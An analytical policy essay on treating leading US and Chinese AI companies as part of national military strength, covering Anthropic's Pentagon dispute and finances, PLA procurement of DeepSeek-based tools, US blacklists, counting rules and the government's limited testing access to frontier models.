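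Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $81 billion by 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its $200 million Pentagon contract would be 0.2 per cent of that. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026), so it took in the contract's full value roughly every 26 hours. A contract of the same size would be 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's annual rate of about $50 billion.

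The Pentagon can pay for a special version of a product, such as Claude Gov, but it is too small a customer to have much influence on a company's main research. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that governments use their purchasing to demand safe and secure AI. This could work if banks and hospitals adopted the same standards, but the Pentagon's spending alone would have little effect.

The Pentagon can hurt a company far more than its spending suggests. Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly because other customers might leave. Defence contractors might have to drop Claude. One partner had already switched to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more. Negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions had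 also run into trouble.

Anthropic had good reason to stress the damage because it was suing the government at the time. Its revenue rate then more than quadrupled in eight months, so the fears were probably exaggerated. But nobody saw what the full measures would have done, because a judge temporarily blocked the government's actions within weeks. The episode suggests that the government can punish a leading AI company but can't stop its growth, at least while commercial demand is rising this fast.

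### Can the capability shrink?

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for companies to raise money, which matters most to those that spend more than they earn, but existing model weights and computers remain.

In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Its annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

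Investors were still willing to discuss terms in November, when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had put off listing its shares until 2027. Raising $50 billion at that valuation would mean selling about 4 per cent of the company. If the valuation halved, it would mean selling 7 or 8 per cent, which would be unwelcome but bearable for the existing owners. OpenAI's next models would be in danger if investors stopped offering money at all.

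Anthropic looks much safer. It was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. But it has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Even if it used all its cash, it would need about $77 billion more a year through 2030, nearly as much as its annual revenue at October's rate. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

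The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, and would have to keep 40 to 50 per cent of that revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 per cent in the second quarter. If that share fell below 35 per cent, the company's fair value would drop by 70 to 81 per cent. Anthropic could still be a large and useful business at that value, but it would probably have to cut its plans for new computers.

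A country would not necessarily lose computing capacity if an AI company ran into financial trouble. SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI, rents computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with ninety days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial blog post by capefearadvisors that cites SpaceX's prospectus. If Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX could use the machines itself or rent them to someone else. The United States would have as many chips as before, and the government might be able to rent them more cheaply. The research team would be harder to preserve, because its members could join other companies or leave the field.

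Ownership can also change, though not easily. Under the arrangements described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors. An outsider therefore couldn't take control just by buying shares on the stock exchange. These rules offer less protection if the company cannot pay its debts, since creditors might want to sell its computers and model weights to separate buyers. The US government could stop a sale to a foreign company, as it stopped Fujitsu from buying Fairchild in the 1980s, but it would still need someone to pay for the next model.

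Governments also cut and sell off their arsenals. But a stored missile stays usable for years on a small maintenance budget, while a hosted model needs electricity, staff and rented computers every day.

Financial trouble could also hit several suppliers at once. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it tied its investments in OpenAI to promises to buy Nvidia chips. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that such circular deals can make demand look stronger than it is and spread one company's problems to the others. A government that signed up eight vendors in case one refused a mission might find several cutting back in the same month. Google should be more resilient because it has large revenues from other businesses, but even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

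A war could cause a funding crisis for AI companies, and that would be the worst time for one. Most of the factories that can make the most advanced AI chips are in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade would threaten the supply of new chips and probably frighten investors just as American forces needed more computing power. An assessor of that scenario should not assume that the companies would keep growing at their peacetime rate.

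### What keeps companies out of defence work?

Before the dispute over Claude, people usually blamed red tape for the Pentagon's difficulty in attracting commercial AI firms. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms. They generally found the Pentagon an attractive customer, despite its contracting process. Bowne, a military lawyer, concluded that procurement law was among the biggest obstacles. Traditional contracts fix the requirements at the start and impose rules that commercial firms don't face elsewhere. AI developers prefer to negotiate, start quickly and change the product as they learn what works.

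Bowne's main remedy was wider use of "other transactions", agreements that fall outside most of the ordinary procurement rules. The two sides can negotiate terms such as intellectual property, build a prototype, and adjust it with the people who will use it. Bowne wanted Congress to broaden the Pentagon's authority to make these agreements, and he wanted the Pentagon to train more officials to use them. He also called for research on whether the Pentagon's slow budgeting system drives firms away.

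The Pentagon now awards some flexible agreements much faster, so speed is becoming less of an obstacle. The other advantage of these agreements is that companies can negotiate the terms, but the Pentagon insists on "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract, so companies can't negotiate a term that matters greatly to some of them.

The risk to a company's other business may now be the larger deterrent. For a company with $81 billion in annual revenue, losing 1 per cent of its commercial sales would cost about four times the value of a $200 million defence contract. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Technology trade groups argued in their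 *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Industry Trade Associations, 2026) that the government's action also imposed heavy compliance burdens on companies with no part in the dispute.

Better contract forms cannot remove that risk. A promise that a company would lose only the contract if negotiations failed might do more to attract the largest developers. Smaller firms, for which a defence contract could be a large share of revenue, would probably gain more from Bowne's reforms.

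### The case for the market

Markets have produced more AI capability than any government programme, and they did so through the same incentives that make commercial AI seem an unreliable foundation for military strength. Competition shortens the life of each model and forces companies to build the next one. The hope of enormous profits persuades investors to pay for computers that no defence budget would cover. Anthropic expects to spend more under its existing commitments by the end of 2030 than the whole federal government would spend on AI research in a century at its 2025 rate of about $4.2 billion a year, although much of Anthropic's money will go on serving customers.

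The record supports this reply, but no government has spent comparable sums on building its own frontier models, so nobody knows how well a serious attempt would do. Gertz and Kilcrease contrast AI with nuclear technology, where the US government built the bomb before private companies began running power stations. A state can lead when it wants something badly enough and has no civilian market to rely on. The case for the market is therefore strongest for abilities that businesses also want, such as programming and analysis, and weakest for those that only armies need.

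An assessor should compare the companies with a realistic alternative, rather than with an ideal supplier that is equally capable, always solvent and fully obedient. The best published Chinese models, which China's army can download, were roughly four to eight months behind American ones in 2026. If a government programme gave the Pentagon complete control but ran a year behind the companies, American forces would have worse models than those.

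## Do Chinese AI companies count towards China's military strength?

The Chinese government has much more legal power over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones. But to count a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot towards China's military strength, an assessor would also need to know whether China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the model, how long they take to field it, and who else has it. There is less public evidence on this for the PLA than for American forces. It suggests that the PLA is eager for commercial AI but buys it in small amounts, often from little-known firms.

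### Military-civil fusion

Chinese leaders have tried to connect civilian and defence industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. In 2007 Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion, a policy of joining civilian industry and research to military needs, and Xi Jinping has since made it central to his defence plans. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes two main aims. Beijing wants the PLA to draw on civilian technology and private firms to compete for contracts that used to go overwhelmingly to state-owned companies.

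China's military-civil fusion reforms have had mixed results over the past decade. Officials now use the term less often in public, though their goals seem unchanged. The policy suggests that the military and civilian sectors were far apart, because a government that could already get what it needed from private firms would have had less reason to change how it buys.

### What the party-state can demand

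China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. The 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law gives the government further powers once the state orders a mobilization. It can then requisition civilian facilities, equipment and supplies, with compensation for the owners' losses, and require most working-age adults to help support the armed forces. The US government's powers to compel an AI company are narrower and largely untested.

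The mobilization law plainly covers an AI company's data centres. It less obviously covers model weights, but a Chinese company is unlikely to challenge the army in court over whether it does.

Beijing's informal power may matter more in peacetime. The Communist Party has branches inside many private companies, and regulators control licences and share listings. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The next year they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Alibaba's managers would probably hesitate to refuse a request from the army.

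The government has more influence over some companies than others. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to a congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot depend on whoever can supply them with computing power. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and foreign customers it could lose.

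### What the PLA buys

The best public evidence comes from the PLA's procurement notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded and published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract details, and checked some results by hand. They defined AI broadly, including drones, simulators and smart factories as well as language models.

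Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than any other group, but state-owned firms received most of the money.

| Type of supplier | Known contract value | Share of the total | Average contract |
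|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. iFlytek Digital was the only company outside those groups to win 20 or more contracts. It has close links to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has helped the government run surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. Military-civil fusion has therefore brought many new firms into military work without displacing established suppliers.

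The published contract values in the full sample total $535.5 million over two years, less than the value of three contracts the size of Anthropic's with the Pentagon. The PLA was either buying little AI or buying much of it in secret. McFaul and colleagues say their data almost certainly understate the total because the data exclude classified contracts. They also warn that many apparently private suppliers probably have hidden ties to the state. The sample ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released its R1 model, so it is little help in judging how the PLA uses frontier AI.

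The PLA's interest in AI is growing. The number of notices rose by a fifth between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. The PLA's daily newspaper ran 2,513 articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems in 2025, up from 967 in 2018, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals and found demand for AI in every domain, including tools to help commanders make decisions. But these requests don't show whether the PLA received what it asked for. Reuters (2025) found a PLA tender for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, and could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it.

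### DeepSeek in uniform

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, October 2025) reported that the PLA had specifically requested tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months. These are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices that appear on the procurement site each day. But within nine months of R1's release, the PLA was already paying contractors to build on it.

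Private companies that adapt and install the models won most of these contracts. The notices are therefore good evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek works for the PLA. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor can use them without the company's help or consent. PLA researchers adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military use in 2024, which did not make Meta part of China's defence industry.

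One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-employee company in a coal-mining region of China. It has clearance for classified work and relies mainly on Huawei's chips. In February 2026, the PLA banned it from military contracts for a year for submitting false documents in a bid, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026). Sun concludes that the number of contracts is a poor measure of capability. He also writes that private firms do most of the delivering, but the CSET figures support this only for the number of contracts, not their value.

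Chinese claims about what the models can do need similar caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. That estimate gives the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, so the comparison is not serious. According to a paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, training DeepSeek took about 40 per cent less energy than training models like GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

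Other PLA researchers are more sceptical. Experts at an artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 is too large for small drones, and that another DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also found that the models responded at uneven speeds, and that results were hard to reproduce on a poor network. The clearest example of actual use comes from aircraft design, where a senior engineer who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for research.

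None of this compares with the American use of Claude against Iran, but China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so the lack of a similar Chinese example is weak evidence that the PLA is slower to field AI.

### The American lists

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (Tang, 2026) reports that the list grew from about 130 entities to 188 in June 2026. The additions included Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the robot maker Unitree. Tencent was already on the list, so the United States had now accused three of China's leading AI companies of aiding the Chinese military, according to *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military* (The Straits Times, 2026).

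The Pentagon based its stated case against Alibaba on the company's alleged affiliation with the commission that manages state-owned assets and with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees industrial policy. Alibaba sued, denying any relationship with the commission and saying that it had an independent board and no military licence. The company argued in its petition that every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). Baidu also rejected the label (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

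Alibaba has a good point about regulation. The ministry oversees seven universities that work closely with the PLA, but this doesn't make every firm it regulates a military supplier. Alibaba's denial doesn't settle whether the PLA uses its models, though, because the company publishes the weights of many of them. In October a judge ruled that the government could not deny Pentagon contracts to companies for using lobbying firms that also represent Alibaba (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026)). The ruling left Alibaba on the list. The Chinese drone maker DJI lost its own challenge to the list in 2025 and has appealed.

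Diplomacy also affects which companies appear on American lists. A US government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the panel was concerned about DeepSeek's contribution to China's military and intelligence work. An assessor who relied on the two lists that June would have counted Alibaba but not DeepSeek, even though the PLA asks for DeepSeek's models by name in its tenders.

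### On demand, or at arm's length?

The case for treating Chinese companies as available to the military on demand rests on the mobilization and intelligence laws, the party's presence inside companies, and the example regulators made of Alibaba. A company that wanted to impose Anthropic's two limits on the PLA could not turn to an independent court for protection.

Chan gives evidence for a different view, that these are commercial firms with their own problems. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese companies also want foreign users. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service. Working openly for the PLA could put such business at risk, and it pays badly. The average contract in the private group is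 worth about as much as Alibaba planned to spend on AI every five minutes.

The PLA is also a difficult customer. Sun cites a CSIS database recording the removal of more than 100 senior officers, many in connection with procurement corruption. The purges have weakened the offices that approve and oversee purchases just as China's leaders are demanding more AI. He thinks this favours small firms that can deliver quickly, but it also makes it easier for them to exaggerate what they can do.

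Each view is right about some of the things the PLA might want. The companies' willingness to help hardly matters for open-weight models, because both sides' forces can download them. In a long war, Beijing could probably take over data centres faster than Washington could, but it would gain far fewer advanced chips by doing so.

Beijing depends on Chinese companies for future models, much as Washington depends on American ones. If the PLA requisitioned scarce chips to run today's models, the companies would have fewer for training the next ones. Soviet leaders had even wider powers, yet Soviet computing still lagged by years. China's companies are much closer to the frontier than Soviet computer makers were, but a government order still can't supply the chips they lack.

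The greatest uncertainty is about internal models, which a Chinese company might share with the PLA or the intelligence services without public notice. The intelligence law would make it hard for the company to refuse. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but an assessor couldn't expect to see any if it had.

### How each side reads the other's companies

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Xiao's 2025 Columbia University doctoral thesis, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study the effect on the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It found that PLA publications on AI rose significantly after the match. The thesis used the synthetic control method, which combines several comparison series to match the real one before an event,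 then uses that combination to estimate what would have happened without the event. The estimated effect is the difference between the real series and the combined one afterwards.

Xiao also found that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Xiao as writing that they saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities". This reading was at best premature, since DeepMind had its headquarters in London and its parent company, Google, chose to leave Project Maven two years later. It still seems to have turned the PLA's attention to AI, although a rise in publications doesn't show that the PLA gained any new capability.

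American officials make a similar assumption about Chinese firms, and military-civil fusion gives them some reason to. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that governments judge a technology partly by the country that holds it. The more a state controls its companies and mixes civilian with military industry, the harder it is for a rival to tell peaceful uses from threatening ones. Kot traces how US export controls moved from blocking particular military users to restricting advanced technology for all of China. The paper studies only one rivalry, so it can't show how far the pattern holds elsewhere.

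Treating companies as part of a country's military strength can partly make them so. Chip controls leave Chinese AI firms more dependent on Huawei hardware and on the state's favour, and Sun argues that this gives them a reason to prove their loyalty by winning PLA contracts. A company that has already lost foreign customers because the United States blacklisted it also has less to lose from working for the PLA. The Pentagon's demand that AI companies accept "any lawful use" likewise gives Chinese analysts better grounds than they had in 2016 for treating American companies as part of the state.

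A mistaken reading could also make war more likely. Patell and Guest model a state that fears its rival will gain an overwhelming advantage from AI and use it. That state holds back from attacking first only if:

chance that the rival uses its advantage × loss if it does ≤ cost of attacking first

Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival gained a decisive advantage from AI, and 20 if it attacked first to prevent this. It waits as long as it puts the chance of the larger loss at 20 per cent or less. If Beijing believed that American companies were independent of the government, it might put the chance at 10 per cent and wait. If it saw them as an arm of the Pentagon, it might put the chance at 30 per cent and consider an attack worthwhile, even though nothing about the companies had changed. Patell and Guest stress that AI may never give anyone such an advantage, and researchers disagree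 widely about how likely a preventive war is.

### Counting both sides by the same rules

An American assessor could easily count every Chinese company, because Beijing could compel it to help the military, but count only the American companies with Pentagon contracts. Suppose each country has eight equally good AI companies, and each country's forces use models from four of them. Counting this way would put China ahead by eight to four, although the two sides are equal. If American forces used models from all eight of their companies and the PLA still used models from four, the count would be tied even though the United States was ahead.

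A Chinese assessor could make the opposite mistake by counting every American company as an arm of the state while discounting Chinese companies because the PLA buys slowly. Each government would then overestimate the other, and both might spend more to close gaps that don't exist.

The remedy is to choose a rule and apply it to both countries. Three rules give quite different answers:

| Rule for counting a company's AI | American companies | Chinese companies |
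|---|---|---|
| The armed forces already use it | Several count, on strong evidence | DeepSeek's models count, on weaker evidence |
| The armed forces could use it without the company's consent | Open-weight models and copies already delivered count | Most leading released models count, because their weights are public |
| The government could compel the company in a war | Doubtful for new or unreleased models | Nearly all count, at least on paper |

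The right rule for counting these companies depends on the conflict being assessed. For a war that starts next month, documented military use is the best guide, while the state's legal powers over companies matter more if the fighting lasts for years. If the right rule is unclear, an assessor can make the comparison under more than one and see whether the conclusion changes.

Even the same rule applied to both countries can mislead if one discloses more than the other. The Pentagon announces its AI vendors and user numbers, and American courts publish details of its disputes. China has already restricted foreign access to company registers and court records, and it could do the same with the PLA's procurement notices. The PLA's documented use of Chinese AI would then fall even if its actual use did not.

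## What would it take to assess the leading companies directly?

A counting rule settles which frontier models to include in a net assessment, but the assessment also requires predicting what the companies behind them will do next, because a handful of companies decide which models exist and who may use them. One way to predict this is to study each company the way Marshall and Loftus studied the Soviet military, as an organisation with its own habits, factions and mistaken beliefs.

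### What an assessor would want to know

An assessor would need to know what each company rewards. If teams gain most from raising revenue, improving test scores or publishing research, they may neglect a militarily useful ability that does none of these. Pay plans and promotion rules would be direct evidence. The division of computing power between teams might be even better evidence, because computing power is scarce and giving more to one project leaves less for the others. Outsiders see almost none of this, although job advertisements give some idea of which teams are growing.

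An assessor needs to know how the company makes decisions. Its voting rules show who has the final say, but its past choices are likely to reveal more, just as Marshall and Loftus learned more from what the Soviets had built than from Soviet doctrine. These choices include which models the company held back, which customers it refused and how it answered government pressure. The assessor can list them and compare each with what one would have predicted from the company's published policies. Lawsuits help a great deal because they bring out documents that nobody wrote for the public, such as Amodei's emails with the Pentagon.

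An assessor would ask what a company's leaders think they do better than their rivals. A share prospectus is better evidence of this than a speech, since American securities law can penalize false statements to investors. Asking about beliefs also guards against mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that larger language models will lead to human-level AI and think such AI will need a body. A Chinese company that shares this view might trail on language benchmarks partly because it is putting its effort elsewhere.

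An assessment would need to establish who inside the company can change its leaders' minds. Researchers, sales teams, investors and cloud providers want different things. Open letters, court briefs and resignations are evidence that a faction exists, but not that it usually wins. Former employees could say more, though those who left in anger may not be typical.

The answers are useful only if they lead to predictions that someone can check. In January 2026, for example, an assessor could have estimated the chance that Anthropic would accept "any lawful use" of Claude. The company had always prohibited two of the uses at issue and tied those limits to its founding purpose, so an assessor with a good profile of the company would probably have judged refusal more likely. Assessors should record such forecasts in advance because the outcome is easy to explain in hindsight.

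AI companies may be harder to predict than armies. Marshall could rely on large bureaucracies to repeat their routines, but a few founders can redirect a company in a week, and the people described in a profile may have left a year later.

### Ford's proposal

Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, and Dawn Meyerriecks, a former head of science and technology at the CIA, argued in *Science and Technology Net Assessment and Competitive Strategy* (2022) that the government should compare countries' technology as systematically as it had compared their military forces. They called this science and technology net assessment. It is broader than the net technical assessment that Schmid and colleagues developed for the Pentagon because it also serves departments such as Commerce, State and the Treasury.

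Ford and Meyerriecks complained that no single agency was responsible for this work. They said intelligence agencies gave little priority to corporate research, venture capital or commercial competition, and that analysts tended to assume that "if we haven't stolen it, it can't be that important". They thought this was often backwards for technology, where public information gives analysts a better starting point for deciding what to collect secretly. They also noted that intelligence agencies are generally not allowed to analyse American capabilities in the way a net assessment requires.

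They made four recommendations:

- Start with a few pilot assessments that are important but small enough to succeed.
- Build a national programme from them, using existing budgets and staff with technical or business experience.
- Create a support organisation that draws on universities, industry and federally funded research centres, which are non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government.
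- Make foreign science and technology a priority for the intelligence agencies.

They mainly wanted expertise from industry. The assessors would borrow companies' methods for analysing competitors and work with people who had taken an invention from the laboratory to production. Companies would also receive some of the findings.

The proposal works less well when the companies are the subject of the assessment. Ford and Meyerriecks didn't explain how the government would get a company's private records, or what would happen if the company refused to provide them. The government would also be relying on an AI company's expertise to assess that same company. MITRE, which published the paper, runs federally funded research centres and would probably gain from the third recommendation, although the case for using such centres is reasonable.

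### What the government can already see

The federal government does have some access to the companies, nearly all of it by consent.

| Arrangement | Position in late 2026 | Basis | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Announced with five companies | Voluntary agreements | Tests of models before and after release |
| Cyber testing framework | Final since August, but not public | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Up to 30 days' early access to models that are strong at hacking |
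| Technical metrics | Partial and irregular | Each company's choice | Whatever the company publishes |
| Reports on risks from internal models | Proposed | A bill introduced in July 2026 | Regular confidential summaries |
| Government staff inside companies | Proposed | Would need consent or a new law | A view of research and internal use |

The testing agreements are the most useful of these for a net assessment. One of their stated purposes is to help the government understand the state of international AI competition. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security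 Testing*). Developers often provide CAISI with versions that have fewer safeguards or none, and the agreements also allow testing on classified systems.

The cyber framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model still under development. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

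TechTarget reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). TechTarget adds that taking part may become an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts.

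Even if every company took part, the order would leave large gaps. If a company finishes a model on 1 January, uses it internally, and plans to give it to partners on 1 July, the government might not get access until June, after the company has used the model for five months. If the company never plans to release the model, the 30-day period never begins. A model that is excellent at military planning but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, but the order's access rules are written almost entirely for AI as a means of attack.

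The order also lets companies attach conditions on how the government uses what it learns. Those conditions could stop testers from sharing their results with a net assessor, even one in the same building. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because the rules are secret. The White House had finalised the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that officials later refused to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. Lawmakers had already attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models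 break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

Hiding the test questions makes sense, since a company could train its model to answer them, but hiding the rules on access is much harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake.

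### A very small testing centre

CAISI, now CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic spent $10 million on computing roughly every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In November ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had appeared in September.

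According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. Critics of the move fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings, while supporters hope it will bring more influence and money. Both could happen. Under this arrangement, an assessor inside the government might get results sooner but would have less reason to trust a result that suited the president.

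In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton now oversees intelligence on Chinese companies and has a say in how Washington deals with American ones, so his office could compare the two. But Reuters describes his task as maintaining American leadership, which gives him an incentive that could bias his judgment of whether America leads.

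### Proposals for closer access

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants a much stronger testing centre. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving it at least $84 million a year, and they had earlier suggested a staff of 184. They also want the centre to place employees inside the leading companies to follow major research projects, the use of internal models and attitudes to risk.

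The government could station its own staff inside the companies. The Pentagon already keeps staff at large arms factories to oversee its contracts, and American bank regulators keep examiners at the biggest banks. People on site learn things that never reach a formal report, such as which project has quietly failed. They can also start to see everything from the company's point of view, so the government would need to rotate them and compare their accounts with test results.

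Fist and colleagues also ask companies to disclose information in five categories:

- the science behind general AI progress
- how well AI can do particular research tasks
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how the company manages the risks of doing so, including incidents
- the principles that developers train a model to follow

They are concerned about the danger of AI that improves AI, rather than the military balance, but the information would be useful for assessing both. The first three categories would help an assessor forecast when a better model might arrive, and the last could help predict which military requests a model would refuse. Companies used to share more of this information. For example, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020.

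Most of these disclosures would remain voluntary. Fist and colleagues want legal requirements only for information about risk, incidents and the principles behind models, and they also want protection for whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement is aimed at military usefulness, so a powerful internal model that caused no incident might appear in the reports only as a risk.

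Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report from November 2025, doubt that voluntary sharing will last, because companies will have more to lose from openness as their models improve. They recommend preparing a plan for mandatory sharing and testing in case voluntary sharing fails. The Pentagon has since labeled Anthropic a security risk, which strengthens their argument by giving companies good reason to wonder how officials might use what they share.

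### Two profiles from public documents

The table outlines what an assessor could learn about Anthropic and DeepSeek from public documents and reporting. "Blank" marks information an assessor would need but can't establish from these sources.

| | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A founders' company has 50.1% of most shareholder votes, and a trust will generally choose most directors | Began as a side project of a trading firm. Blank: what officials ask of it privately |
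| Money | $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $900.9 billion of spending commitments | Blank: revenue, losses and reserves |
| Apparent aim | AI that does the research for better AI | Human-level AI, according to its chief executive. Blank: what it would give up to get there |
| Released models | Hosted, with the weights kept private | Open weights, about eight months behind in the US government's test of V4 Pro |
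| Internal models | At least one appears stronger than its best public model. Blank: how well it does military tasks | Blank |
| Computing | Nearly $10 billion of spending in one quarter, much of it on rented machines. Blank: the shares for research and customers | Blank: total capacity and how much of it is reliable |
| Military use | Used against Iran; the Pentagon has since moved most classified work elsewhere, but the NSA reportedly uses Mythos | The PLA asks for its models by name. Blank: whether the company helps |
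| Limits on use | Refused two uses at great commercial risk | Blank: whether it has ever refused the state |
| Factions | Blank: who can overrule the research leaders | Blank |

Anthropic's column is fuller mainly because the company was preparing to sell shares and fighting the government in court. No law requires AI companies to give military analysts this kind of information, so a private American company with no lawsuit would have many more blanks.

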